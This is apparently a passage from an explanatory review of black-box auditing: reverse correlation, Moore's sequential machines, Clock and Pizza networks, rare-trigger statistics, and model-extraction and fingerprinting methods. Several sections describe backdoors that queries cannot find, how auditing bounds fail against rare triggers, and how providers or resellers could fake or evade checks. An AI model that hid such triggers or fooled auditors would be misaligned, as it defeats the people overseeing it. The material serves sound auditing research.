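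Murray and Gold tested this with Kanizsa squares, in which four discs with missing wedges create the illusion of a square, including edges across the empty gaps. Observers judged whether the square was fat or thin. An earlier experiment with added noise had shown that observers relied on one or two whole vertical sides of the square, including the gaps, but used the edges of a single disc when the discs were turned so that no square appeared. Murray and Gold repeated the task with Bubbles and three new observers, and reported that the method drastically changed observers' strategies.

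Gosselin and Schyns disagreed on both points. According to *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (Murray and Gold, 2004), they accepted the proof but considered the linear model too limited to guide research on how people categorise what they see. They also argued that an experimenter could recover the template by using one-pixel windows and dividing the result by the difference between the two images. Murray and Gold answered that this division is impossible where the images are identical and greatly magnifies sampling error where they are nearly identical. People do use such places, for instance when they judge whether two lines are aligned and use a line that never moves as a landmark.

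Gosselin and Schyns also presented new face experiments in which people seemed to use similar strategies with both methods. Murray and Gold pointed out that one of these experiments used 400 to 700 tiny windows, while earlier Bubbles studies had used about 25 larger ones. They agreed that many tiny windows would disturb people less, but insisted, rightly, that success with faces didn't make up for the failure with Kanizsa squares. An experimenter who uses Bubbles on a new task can't assume that people will behave as they do with the whole image. But Murray and Gold's preference for added noise rests largely on the linear model, and added noise can alter behaviour too, as Conrey and Gold's results suggest.

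### Convincing faces from random answers

Social psychologists use reverse correlation to study how people imagine things such as a trustworthy face or a typical member of an ethnic group. In the usual version, a participant sees the same face twice, once with a noise pattern and once with its opposite, and picks the one that fits the description better. The experimenter averages the chosen noise patterns and lays the result over the original face. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019) warn in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images* that this always produces a picture of a face, even if the participant chose at random.

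Researchers usually average the images within each group of participants and ask new people to rate the averages. Cone and colleagues (2020) identified a statistical flaw in this design in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*. *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations* explains that the test on the ratings doesn't account for chance differences that arose when the first participants made the images. Suppose both groups answered at random and one average face happens to look slightly friendlier. If 200 raters see the same two faces, most may notice the difference, and the result will be highly significant. Adding raters makes this false positive more likely, because the chance difference arose among the people who made the images.

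Brinkman and colleagues proposed a measure, infoVal, that needs no raters. It uses the length of a classification image, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Random choices tend to cancel and give a short length, while consistent choices give a longer one. The experimenter simulates 10,000 participants who answer the same trials at random, and calculates

infoVal = (observed length − median simulated length) / (1.4826 × MAD)

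where MAD is the median distance of the simulated lengths from their own median. A value above 1.96 counts as evidence that the answers weren't random. Brinkman and colleagues had people choose the more male or more female face on 1,000 trials, and 68% of participants in the laboratory and 54% of those online exceeded this threshold.

These percentages are too high because the code didn't match the formula. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, found that the code omitted the factor of 1.4826 and calculated length as a sum of absolute values. When they repeated one of the simulations with the correct formula, the share of purely random participants above the threshold fell from 4.1% to 0.6%. For participants who answered three quarters of the trials at random, the share fell from 55% to 30%. The corrected measure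 produces few false positives, but it misses many weak signals.

A high infoVal also doesn't show what the participant had in mind. In Brinkman and colleagues' simulations, the participants who weren't answering randomly chose the brighter image, and they easily passed. Someone who chose the brighter image when asked for a trustworthy face would also pass.

For maps of single observers, *Information processing correlates of a size-contrast illusion* uses a similar safeguard against chance. It keeps the observer's answers, replaces the noise with samples the observer never saw, and recomputes the map 200 times. Any weight in the real map that lies well outside the range of the recomputed weights is unlikely to be due to chance.

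### Assumptions behind a recovered template

To treat a classification image as an observer's template, an experimenter has to assume that:

- the observer bases each answer on a single weighted sum of the stimulus, and a higher sum always makes the same answer more likely;
- the weights stay the same from trial to trial, with no search over positions and no switching between templates;
- the noise, or the windows, don't change how the observer does the task;
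- the noise varies every feature that the observer uses, and the analysis corrects for any correlations within it;
- internal noise is independent of the external noise, and there are enough trials to distinguish the map from one that random answers would produce.

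## Can inputs and outputs settle which mechanism is inside?

An auditor who knows exactly which output follows from every possible input may still be unable to tell how the system computes those outputs, because two systems can work differently inside and give the same output for every input.

### Experiments on a sealed machine

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, studied this problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He considered machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step the experimenter enters a symbol, the machine moves to a new state that depends on the symbol and the old state, and the new state determines the output. The experimenter can choose the inputs and record the outputs but can't open the machine.

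A box has one button and one lamp. The lamp starts off, and each press switches it on or off. The box might have two states, one for lamp on and one for lamp off. Or it might have four, counting presses as 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again, with the lamp lit at 1 and 3. No sequence of presses can distinguish these two boxes. Such systems are called observationally equivalent, and an experimenter who can only press the button and watch the lamp can't even find out how many states the box has.

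The experimenter can still learn something about the inside. Moore proved that if a machine can get from any of its states to any other, exactly one equivalent machine has the fewest states, ignoring what the states are called. For the lamp box, this is the two-state version. It predicts every response and shows that the box must remember at least whether the number of presses so far is odd or even. But it describes only the box's function, and the parts inside may be arranged quite differently.

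The experimenter needs outside information to find even this smallest machine. Moore showed that for any finite experiment there is another machine that would have given the same results but behave differently later. A third box might work normally for a million presses and then stay dark forever. An experimenter who knows that the box has at most four states can rule this out, because a box needs about a million states to count that far. Seven presses are then enough to distinguish the box from any other box with at most four states that behaves differently.

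Knowing the number of states doesn't always make the experiment practical. A box with ten number keys and a lamp that lights only after the right 12-digit code needs just 13 states to track how many correct digits have been entered. But there are a trillion possible codes, and the lamp stays dark for every wrong one.

Moore also found machines in which an experimenter can distinguish any two starting states but can't identify the starting state with a single experiment. The inputs that separate one pair of states erase the difference between another pair. Auditors of language models can usually avoid this problem by starting a new conversation for each test. They also tend to know roughly how the model is built, which lets them compute some internal facts, such as its width, from outputs. But they have no useful limit on the number of states, since a large model can be in far more states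 than anyone could test.

### Two ways to add

Addition modulo 59 works like addition on a clock with 59 hours, numbered 0 to 58. When a sum reaches 59 or more, it wraps round, so 40 + 30 = 11. One program could do this with a lookup table that stores the answers to all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums. Another could use trigonometry. It places each number t on a circle at the angle wt, where w = 2π/59, and then adds a and b in three steps:

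1. It finds the coordinates of the two points, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. It multiplies and combines the coordinates to get the point at the sum of the two angles:
   cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
   sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
3. It gives every candidate answer c the score cos w(a+b−c) and picks the highest.

For 40 + 30, the score is exactly 1 for the answer 11 and about 0.994 for its neighbours, 10 and 12. The two programs agree on all 3,481 sums. An auditor who submitted them all would have a complete and correct description of the function, but no evidence about which program was running.

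Someone who could damage the programs could quickly tell them apart, because erasing one entry from the table makes one sum wrong, while changing w in the trigonometric program makes many wrong. An unusual input might also distinguish them. If the API accepts the number 60, the trigonometric program treats it as 1, but the table has no row for it. Two systems can therefore be equivalent on one set of inputs but not on a larger one. Similarly, a more detailed output may distinguish systems that give identical answers.

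### What the logits reveal

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an example of this in trained neural networks. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add modulo 59. One network had ordinary attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input, and the other had its attention fixed at a constant value. Both learned to add perfectly.

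The network with ordinary attention used the trigonometric procedure above, called the Clock. The other network used a procedure called the Pizza, which also places a and b on a circle but then takes the midpoint between them. The line from the centre of the circle through this midpoint indicates the sum. The closer a and b are to being opposite each other, the nearer the midpoint is to the centre and the harder the line is to determine.

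This difference shows up in the logits, the raw scores that the network gives to each candidate answer c:

Clock: cos w(a+b−c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the same for every candidate, so it changes the size of the highest score but not which candidate gets it. The table shows three sums with the same answer, for a single circle with w = 2π/59.

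| Sum | Answer | Clock logit for the answer | Pizza logit for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 + 16 | 31 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 23 + 8 | 31 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 30 + 1 | 31 | 1 | 0.03 |

The real networks combined several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair almost opposite on one circle could be closer together on another. The pattern was still visible. The researchers calculated how much the correct answer's logit varied among pairs with the same difference, a − b, and divided this by its variation over all pairs. A result near 0 means that the difference explains most of the variation, as it should for the Pizza. The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the other.

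That calculation needs only inputs and logits. An auditor could run a similar calculation on log-probabilities, because a small Pizza factor brings all the logits closer together, which makes the correct answer less probable. Zhong and colleagues also had stronger evidence from inside the network. When they removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

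Logits helped because the researchers had two precise candidates to compare, and an auditor may not have the right candidates. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves that the researchers didn't analyse in detail. An auditor who assumed that every network was either a Clock or a Pizza would have been wrong about most of them. A large enough lookup table could also imitate any of these networks exactly by storing the logits as well as the answers.

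Researchers also disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method of identifying a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. In one Pizza network, for example, a group of neurons responded to numbers about four apart. Such a group narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and several groups with different spacings can narrow it to one. On this view, the two networks share an algorithm but differ in its details, so an auditor has to decide how much detail counts as part of "the mechanism".

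### How much does a clean test prove?

Modular addition is unusual because an auditor can try every input. For most models, the auditor has to test a sample and reason about the rest. Suppose the auditor draws n inputs at random from the ones the model will meet in use, and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

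The auditor can reject any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 queries without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A lender with 100,000 applications a year could still have up to 30 failures. Statisticians call this method of setting an upper limit the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never occurred in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

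The calculation assumes that the queries are independent and typical of real use. If an auditor writes 100 loan applications and rewords each one 100 times, the result is much weaker evidence than 10,000 separate applications. The auditor also has to recognise a failure when it happens.

Clean replies to random queries are weak evidence against very rare triggers. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates that an auditor needs 2,996 random queries for a 95% chance of hitting a trigger that affects one input in 1,000. For a trigger that affects one input in a billion, the same formula gives about three billion queries, and 10,000 queries have only a one in 100,000 chance of hitting it. If an auditor initially puts the chance that the model has such a trigger at 10%, 10,000 clean replies should lower that estimate only to 9.9999%.

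A trigger that appears in one in a billion queries can still matter, because deployed models handle billions of queries a day (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The trigger may also be much more common in use than in testing. An attacker who knows it can use it every time. It can also be more common without an attacker, as in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car that developers rarely test in snow and then sell to someone who lives where it snows all winter.

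Srivastava also proves a limit on how well anyone can estimate the risk in such cases. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share of real inputs that contain it, L the extra harm it causes on a scale from 0 to 1, and m the number of random test queries. An auditor who doesn't know whether the model is safe or has the trigger will, in at least one of those two cases, have an average error of at least

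(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the trigger appears in one in a billion test inputs but one in ten real inputs, and the model either doesn't react to it or always causes the maximum harm when it appears. The true risk is then either zero or 10%. After 10,000 queries, the auditor's estimate will be wrong by at least 2.5 percentage points on average in one of these two cases, and another 10,000 queries would hardly reduce that minimum error.

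### Choosing queries one at a time

Auditors can use each reply to choose the next input, which helps a lot if the replies contain hints. Suppose a 20-character employer's name triggers the loan model's backdoor, and the API returns log-probabilities. If every correct character made approval slightly more likely, the auditor could try all 36 letters and digits in each position and keep the one that raised the probability most. This would take at most 720 queries, compared with up to 10³¹ for trying every possible name.

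If only the complete string has any effect, each normal reply rules out one string and gives no hint about the others. Srivastava proves that when triggers are scattered unpredictably like this, m queries find one with probability at most mε, however the auditor chooses them. For 10,000 queries and a one-in-a-billion trigger, this bound is again one in 100,000. Srivastava leaves open how much an adaptive search can improve on random testing for models that aren't designed to be this difficult.

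The rule of three doesn't apply to adaptive testing, because the queries aren't a random sample of real use. If the search finds a failure, the auditor knows that the failure exists but not how often it will happen. If the search finds nothing, the auditor can't put an upper limit on the failure rate, although a thorough search may still be good evidence against the kinds of failure it looked for.

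Hints can also help auditors predict failures they haven't yet seen. Jones and colleagues, a team based largely at Anthropic, estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, even when the model normally refused. They found that the highest of these probabilities tends to rise predictably as the number of queries grows. Suppose the most effective of 100 queries works one time in a million (10^6), and the most effective of 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the most effective of 10,000 should work about one time in 460, and the most effective of 100,000 about one time in 60.

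In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of the experiments used log-probabilities, because estimating such small probabilities from repeated answers would take too many queries. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones and that the danger increases gradually from one query to another. It would have nothing to extrapolate from if a trigger had no effect until it was complete.

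*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can hide a behaviour that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find through queries. This doesn't apply to every backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that a defender with the weights and enough examples of the trigger can reconstruct a backdoor that an attacker installed only through the labels of training data.

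### Would opening the model settle it?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a simple algorithm in its internal computations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this approach finds a single correct explanation, where an auditor with an API might find many possible ones. They used networks so small that they could enumerate the candidate explanations.

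Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second isn't, check the reverse, and output 1 if either is true.

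The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit. This gave more than 45,000 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons.

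Their second approach started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed those neurons' activations and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match them to groups of neurons in the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but no network in the size comparison had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

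Opening a model is still useful despite these results. A researcher with the weights knows every calculation the network performs, and could immediately distinguish the lookup table for modular addition from the trigonometric program. But the researcher still can't be sure which simplified account of those calculations is right. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from their tiny networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. They also consider the view that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

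### When a functional description is enough

A model affects people only through its outputs, so two lending systems that always give the same answers will approve and refuse the same people. An auditor who knew the output for every possible input would not discover any more refusals by learning the mechanism. To answer questions such as how often the model makes mistakes on ordinary applications, or whether changing the postcode changes the decision, the auditor may need only a description of how outputs depend on inputs and a representative sample.

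The argument is weaker when the claim is about the model's reasons, such as whether it uses postcodes to guess ethnicity. Two models that now give the same output for every input may also diverge when the developer changes them, for example by retraining, because the changes act on different internals.

The more common difficulty is that auditors never have the complete functional description the argument assumes. They have only a sample, and knowing the mechanism can justify conclusions about the inputs they didn't try. Suppose an auditor has checked 500 of the 3,481 sums modulo 59 and found no errors. If the system is a lookup table, any of the other 2,981 entries could be wrong. If the auditor can establish that it uses the trigonometric procedure for every sum, the remaining answers follow from the mathematics.

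## Which internal facts can be computed from outputs?

Different mechanisms can produce identical outputs, but an auditor can establish an internal fact if it is true of every model that could have produced those outputs. Establishing such a fact usually requires some prior knowledge of how the model is built. With that knowledge, researchers have computed the width of commercial language models and reconstructed small neural networks almost completely. They have also developed tests of whether an API serves the model its provider advertises, and some of these tests need no knowledge of the model's design.

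### Width

Just before it chooses a token, a language model holds a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. This number d is the model's width. The model then multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, the output layer, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · h

The vocabulary is usually much larger than d, so d numbers determine a longer list of logits. Suppose a small loan model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of d = 2. The table shows its logits for three prompts.

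| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (2, 1) | Prompt 2, h = (1, 3) | Prompt 3, h = (4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| refuse | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| refer | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| wait | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| error | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

An auditor who sees only the logits can see that the third list equals the first plus twice the second. The logits for "approve" and "refuse" are enough to find those multipliers, which then give the other three logits. The same is true of any further prompt, because the model has a width of 2 and so all the lists lie in a two-dimensional plane within a five-dimensional space. If the width were 3, the third list would normally not be a combination of the first two, but the fourth would be a combination of the first three.

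The number of independent lists, called the rank, can't exceed d. The rank is only a lower bound on the model's width, since a wider model could leave some of its dimensions unused. Log-probabilities work nearly as well as logits because, within one prompt, they differ from the logits by the same constant for every token, and subtracting each list's average removes it. Rounding errors keep real lists from being exact combinations of one another, so researchers look for the point where the contribution of further dimensions suddenly drops to almost nothing.

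Two teams independently applied this argument to commercial models in 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested it on six models with published weights. For five of them, the estimated width was within about one of the true value. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768 because the model's hidden vectors fill only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then measured five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five results but asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo models.

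In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used nearly 6,000 lists of log-probabilities to estimate GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and each corrupted reply could have added a spurious dimension. That guess relies more on convention than on the data, and babbage-002's confirmed width of 1,536 isn't a power of two. Their guess of about 7 billion active parameters (weights used for any one token) is weaker still, because it assumes the model has the usual proportions for its width.

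### The output layer

The same lists also reveal the output layer, except for the choice of coordinates. If G is any d × d matrix that has an inverse, then

(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h) = W · h

In the miniature model, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector changes none of the logits, so no query can distinguish the two versions. Carlini and colleagues recovered the output layers of ada and babbage up to this ambiguity, for $4 and $12. Once they had aligned the coordinates, the results were nearly identical to the real weights. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the cheaper version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $2,000, but didn't attempt it. They saw no obvious way to continue to the layer below, because the steps before the output layer aren't linear.

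Both teams relied on logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By combining it with log-probabilities, they could work out the complete list of token scores from an API that showed only a few values at a time. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the method, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive.

By mid-2026 most commercial providers had removed logit bias and showed at most the log-probability of the token produced, according to Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. They found that this is still enough to estimate width roughly, with an average error of 23% across 32 open models and an exact answer for four of them. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, they also estimated the number of layers and of parameters from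 response times to long prompts, with an average error of about 53%. Response times also depend on the provider's hardware and software, and Ellis and colleagues haven't tested the method across varied serving environments.

The method typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. Reaching an error of 30% or less cost 12 to 190 times as much as with the earlier approach. The method also needs log-probabilities, so it can't be used on Claude or GPT-6 Astra. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed that returned tokens alone can expose a small model's output layer if customers can still bias tokens.

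An auditor who uses width to check a provider's claims also has to consider that the provider may have faked it. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding extra columns to its output layer and feeding them random noise. A provider selling a small model as a large one could do the same.

### The weights of small networks

For some small networks, researchers can recover nearly all the weights. These networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A network with one input x and one such neuron might compute

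f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 4)

The output is zero until x reaches 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. An auditor who varies x can find the kink and measure the slope, which together determine the function. But 6 · ReLU(x − 2) has the same kink and slope, so the auditor can determine the individual weights only up to a scaling factor. In a layer with several neurons, their order is also arbitrary.

When a ReLU network has many inputs, each neuron in the first layer produces a kink along a flat boundary, whose angle reveals the relative sizes of the neuron's weights. Boundaries from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones, and the amount they bend reveals the weight connecting the two neurons. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves that almost any fully connected ReLU network can be reconstructed this way, up to the order and scaling of its neurons, if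 the boundaries of connected neurons cross and each kink shows in the output. If two boundaries never cross, the weight between the neurons may have no effect on the output, in which case no queries can reveal it.

In practice, Rolnick and Körding reconstructed the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. In *Navigating the Deep* (2025), Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons each. On 73% of the input space, the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's. The smaller of these networks, which processed images of handwritten digits, had about 6,800 parameters.

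Liu and colleagues list five assumptions that they share with earlier work. None of these assumptions normally holds for a large deployed language model, partly for reasons that Carlini and colleagues give.

| Assumption | Large deployed language model |
|---|---|
| The network has only fully connected layers and ReLU neurons | It also has attention and normalisation, and often uses other kinds of neuron |
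| The auditor knows the architecture | The provider usually keeps it secret |
| The auditor can enter any numbers | The input consists of tokens, so the auditor can't change it by a tiny amount |
| The API returns the complete raw output | It returns text and perhaps a few log-probabilities |
| The network computes with 64-bit precision | It often computes with 16 bits or fewer |

Researchers have begun to relax these assumptions. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), Shen, Chen and colleagues reconstructed deep ReLU networks without knowing the number or size of their layers, although they still needed raw outputs. Others work with networks that return only a label, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. But relaxing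 one assumption for a small network is much easier than relaxing all five for a model with billions of weights. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that a provider could defeat their method by adding noise to the outputs.

### Checking a model's identity

An auditor may be able to identify a model without computing anything about its internals. Many customers reach language models through resellers, who can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one they advertise. If the developer of the advertised model offers an official API, an auditor can send the same prompts to the reseller and the official API and compare the replies.

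Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a statistical problem. In their method, Model Equality Testing, the auditor collects many replies from each API and tests whether they could have come from the same distribution. For example, if the official API answers a prompt with "yes" 60% of the time and the reseller's does so 40% of the time, 100 replies from each will usually reveal the difference. But an honest reseller may add its own instructions or use different software, which can also change these percentages. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) rate the method as accurate but not robust to such changes, and too expensive for frequent audits.

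Knowledge Boundary Fingerprinting identifies a model by asking about obscure facts that the official model answers consistently, even if the answer is wrong. Common facts don't distinguish models well because most models know them. The facts can't be too obscure either, because a model may then give a different answer each time. In tests on four models, the official model repeated its earlier answers to the chosen questions 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

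The auditor first asks the official model the questions again to measure how often its answers change. If 20 of 200 answers change, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, the upper end of a one-sided 99% confidence interval. The auditor flags the reseller only if at least 42 of its 200 answers differ from the official ones, because a model with a 16% rate would reach that number less than 5% of the time. A substitute that matched the official answers on 60% of the questions would differ on about 80 and would almost certainly be flagged.

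Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models against one another and detected all 155 substitutions that might save a reseller money or trouble. They had no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. Another 30 comparisons with varied prompts and settings also produced none, but they involved only five models. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the questions were ready.

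In a field study, the test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. No one knows which of these resellers had substituted a model, so the result is a reason to investigate them but doesn't measure the test's accuracy. A reseller that recognises the test's questions can also evade it by sending them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The test needs a trustworthy official API for comparison, so it can't show that the developer itself serves the model it describes.

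Log-probabilities can also help an auditor tell models apart. In the miniature loan model, the log-probability of "wait" is always twice that of "approve" minus that of "refuse", and the same relation holds for the logits. Another model's output layer would almost certainly impose different relations. Finlayson and colleagues showed that such relations can distinguish even successive versions of a model saved during training. If an unannounced update changes the outputs but not the relations, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

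An impostor could learn these relations and adjust its outputs to satisfy them. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore proposes a stronger signature. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the output layer, which confines the logits to the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. In tests with open models, a single complete list of log-probabilities identified the model that produced it. Working out the ellipse from outside would cost an estimated $150,000 in queries for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and for a model with 70 billion parameters the computation alone would take thousands of years. An auditor would therefore need the provider to share the ellipse and to return far more log-probabilities than current commercial APIs do.

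An auditor may need to know only what kind of model an API serves, rather than exactly which one. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) classify a model by comparing its answers with those of reference models whose properties are known. In one experiment, they fine-tuned 100 copies of a small model, half of them on data that included questions about politics and government, and trained a classifier to identify each copy's group from its answers. Questions about politics separated the groups much better than unrelated questions did.

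Helm and colleagues proved that, with enough reference models, the risk of doing no better than chance falls exponentially as the number of queries grows. If the groups differ in only one relevant way and 90% of possible queries reveal nothing about it, the chance that m random queries are all useless is 0.9^m, which falls below 1% at 44 queries. But the classifier can only recognise properties that the reference models represent. A model fine-tuned on different data or for a different purpose might resemble either group for unrelated reasons.

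### Why these facts don't amount to a mechanism

A model's width is the length of its hidden vector. An auditor who knows the loan model's width still doesn't know what any of the numbers in that vector represent, or why the model penalises certain postcodes. The output layer performs only the last step, after most of the model's computation is done.

The layers below the last one can differ without affecting the outputs. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, demonstrated this in a toy model whose inputs used only 8 of 64 available dimensions. In one layer, 1,792 of the 2,048 incoming weights could vary without changing any output. Adding a pair of neurons that cancelled each other out also left the outputs unchanged, so even the number of neurons in that layer could not be determined from them.

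A complete set of weights is much more informative because it specifies every calculation. But many explanations of those calculations may fit equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks.

Identifying the model behind an API can give an auditor access to its weights. If a lender's supposedly purpose-built system turns out to be a relabelled open-weight model, the auditor can study that model's internals directly, though not any hidden prompt or filters the vendor has added. If the model is closed, a successful test shows only that two APIs appear to serve the same model, and the auditor learns nothing more about how it works.

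## What do perturbed inputs show about neural networks and language models?

Artificial networks are in some ways ideal subjects for reverse correlation. They don't get tired, and they allow far more trials than living subjects do. Many also have no internal noise, so they give the same answer every time they are given the same image. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed a million images of pure noise to a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits.

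The network correctly classified 99.2% of the digits in a standard test set. Borji and Lin grouped the noise images by the digit the network assigned them and averaged each group to make ten templates. The templates for 0 to 7 mostly looked like their digits. When Borji and Lin fed all ten back into the network, it classified every one correctly except the 8, which it classified as a 2.

They then used the templates as a classifier. For each test digit, they multiplied the image by every template, pixel by pixel, and chose the template with the highest total. This gave the right answer 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The templates explained little of what the network did with real digits, even though they looked convincing.

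A shortage of trials is probably not the main reason. The formula from psychophysics gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 800 per pixel after a million of these images for a linear observer with two possible answers and no internal noise, which is enough for a nearly perfect template. But this network had ten possible answers and classified most of the noise images as an 8, which left fewer images to average for the other digits. It could also classify an image as a 3 because the image resembled a 3 or because it looked unlike an 8, so each average mixed several templates.

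Borji and Lin repeated the test on logistic regression, a simpler classifier that computes one weighted sum per digit and picks the highest. Its actual weights, used as templates, classified 83.8% of the test digits correctly, but the templates recovered from noise classified only 47.6%. Averaging therefore lost a lot of information even for a linear classifier. The recovered templates didn't look like digits but classified them better than the network's recognisable templates did, so how natural a template looks is a poor guide to how well it describes the classifier.

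### Noise that resembles real inputs

As in experiments with people, reducing the number of dimensions in the noise saves trials. Borji and Lin built structured noise from 960 small striped patterns. They described all 60,000 training images as mixtures of these patterns, found that 250 combinations accounted for 96% of the variation, and mixed those combinations at random. This reduced the noise from 784 dimensions to 250, which would save about two thirds of the trials for a linear observer.

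With a million structured images, the accuracy of the digit templates rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. For a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, accuracy fell from 23.7% to 21.7%. In another version, Borji and Lin briefly trained a second network to generate images with faint traces of digits, and about 100 of these images were enough to compute templates. Both methods need realistic examples. They also make the results harder to interpret, because noise made from pieces of digits can easily average into something that looks like a digit.

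The method barely worked on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. After a million structured-noise images, the best templates classified 0.18% of photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% by chance. The network that produced them assigned no noise images to 564 of the categories, and two other networks put all million images in a single category, which left no differing responses to compare. The test was also unusually hard because the noise images were only 32 pixels wide, while the networks were trained on images 224 pixels wide. Borji and Lin expected more samples to help.

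Neuroscientists have since adapted both added noise and Bubbles for other classifiers, including one that distinguishes speech from music and one that identifies stages of sleep from physiological recordings. They used noisy versions of the training examples when available and made their own noisy samples otherwise. The recovered features were easy to interpret, and for a digit network the method matched leading techniques for explaining image classifiers.

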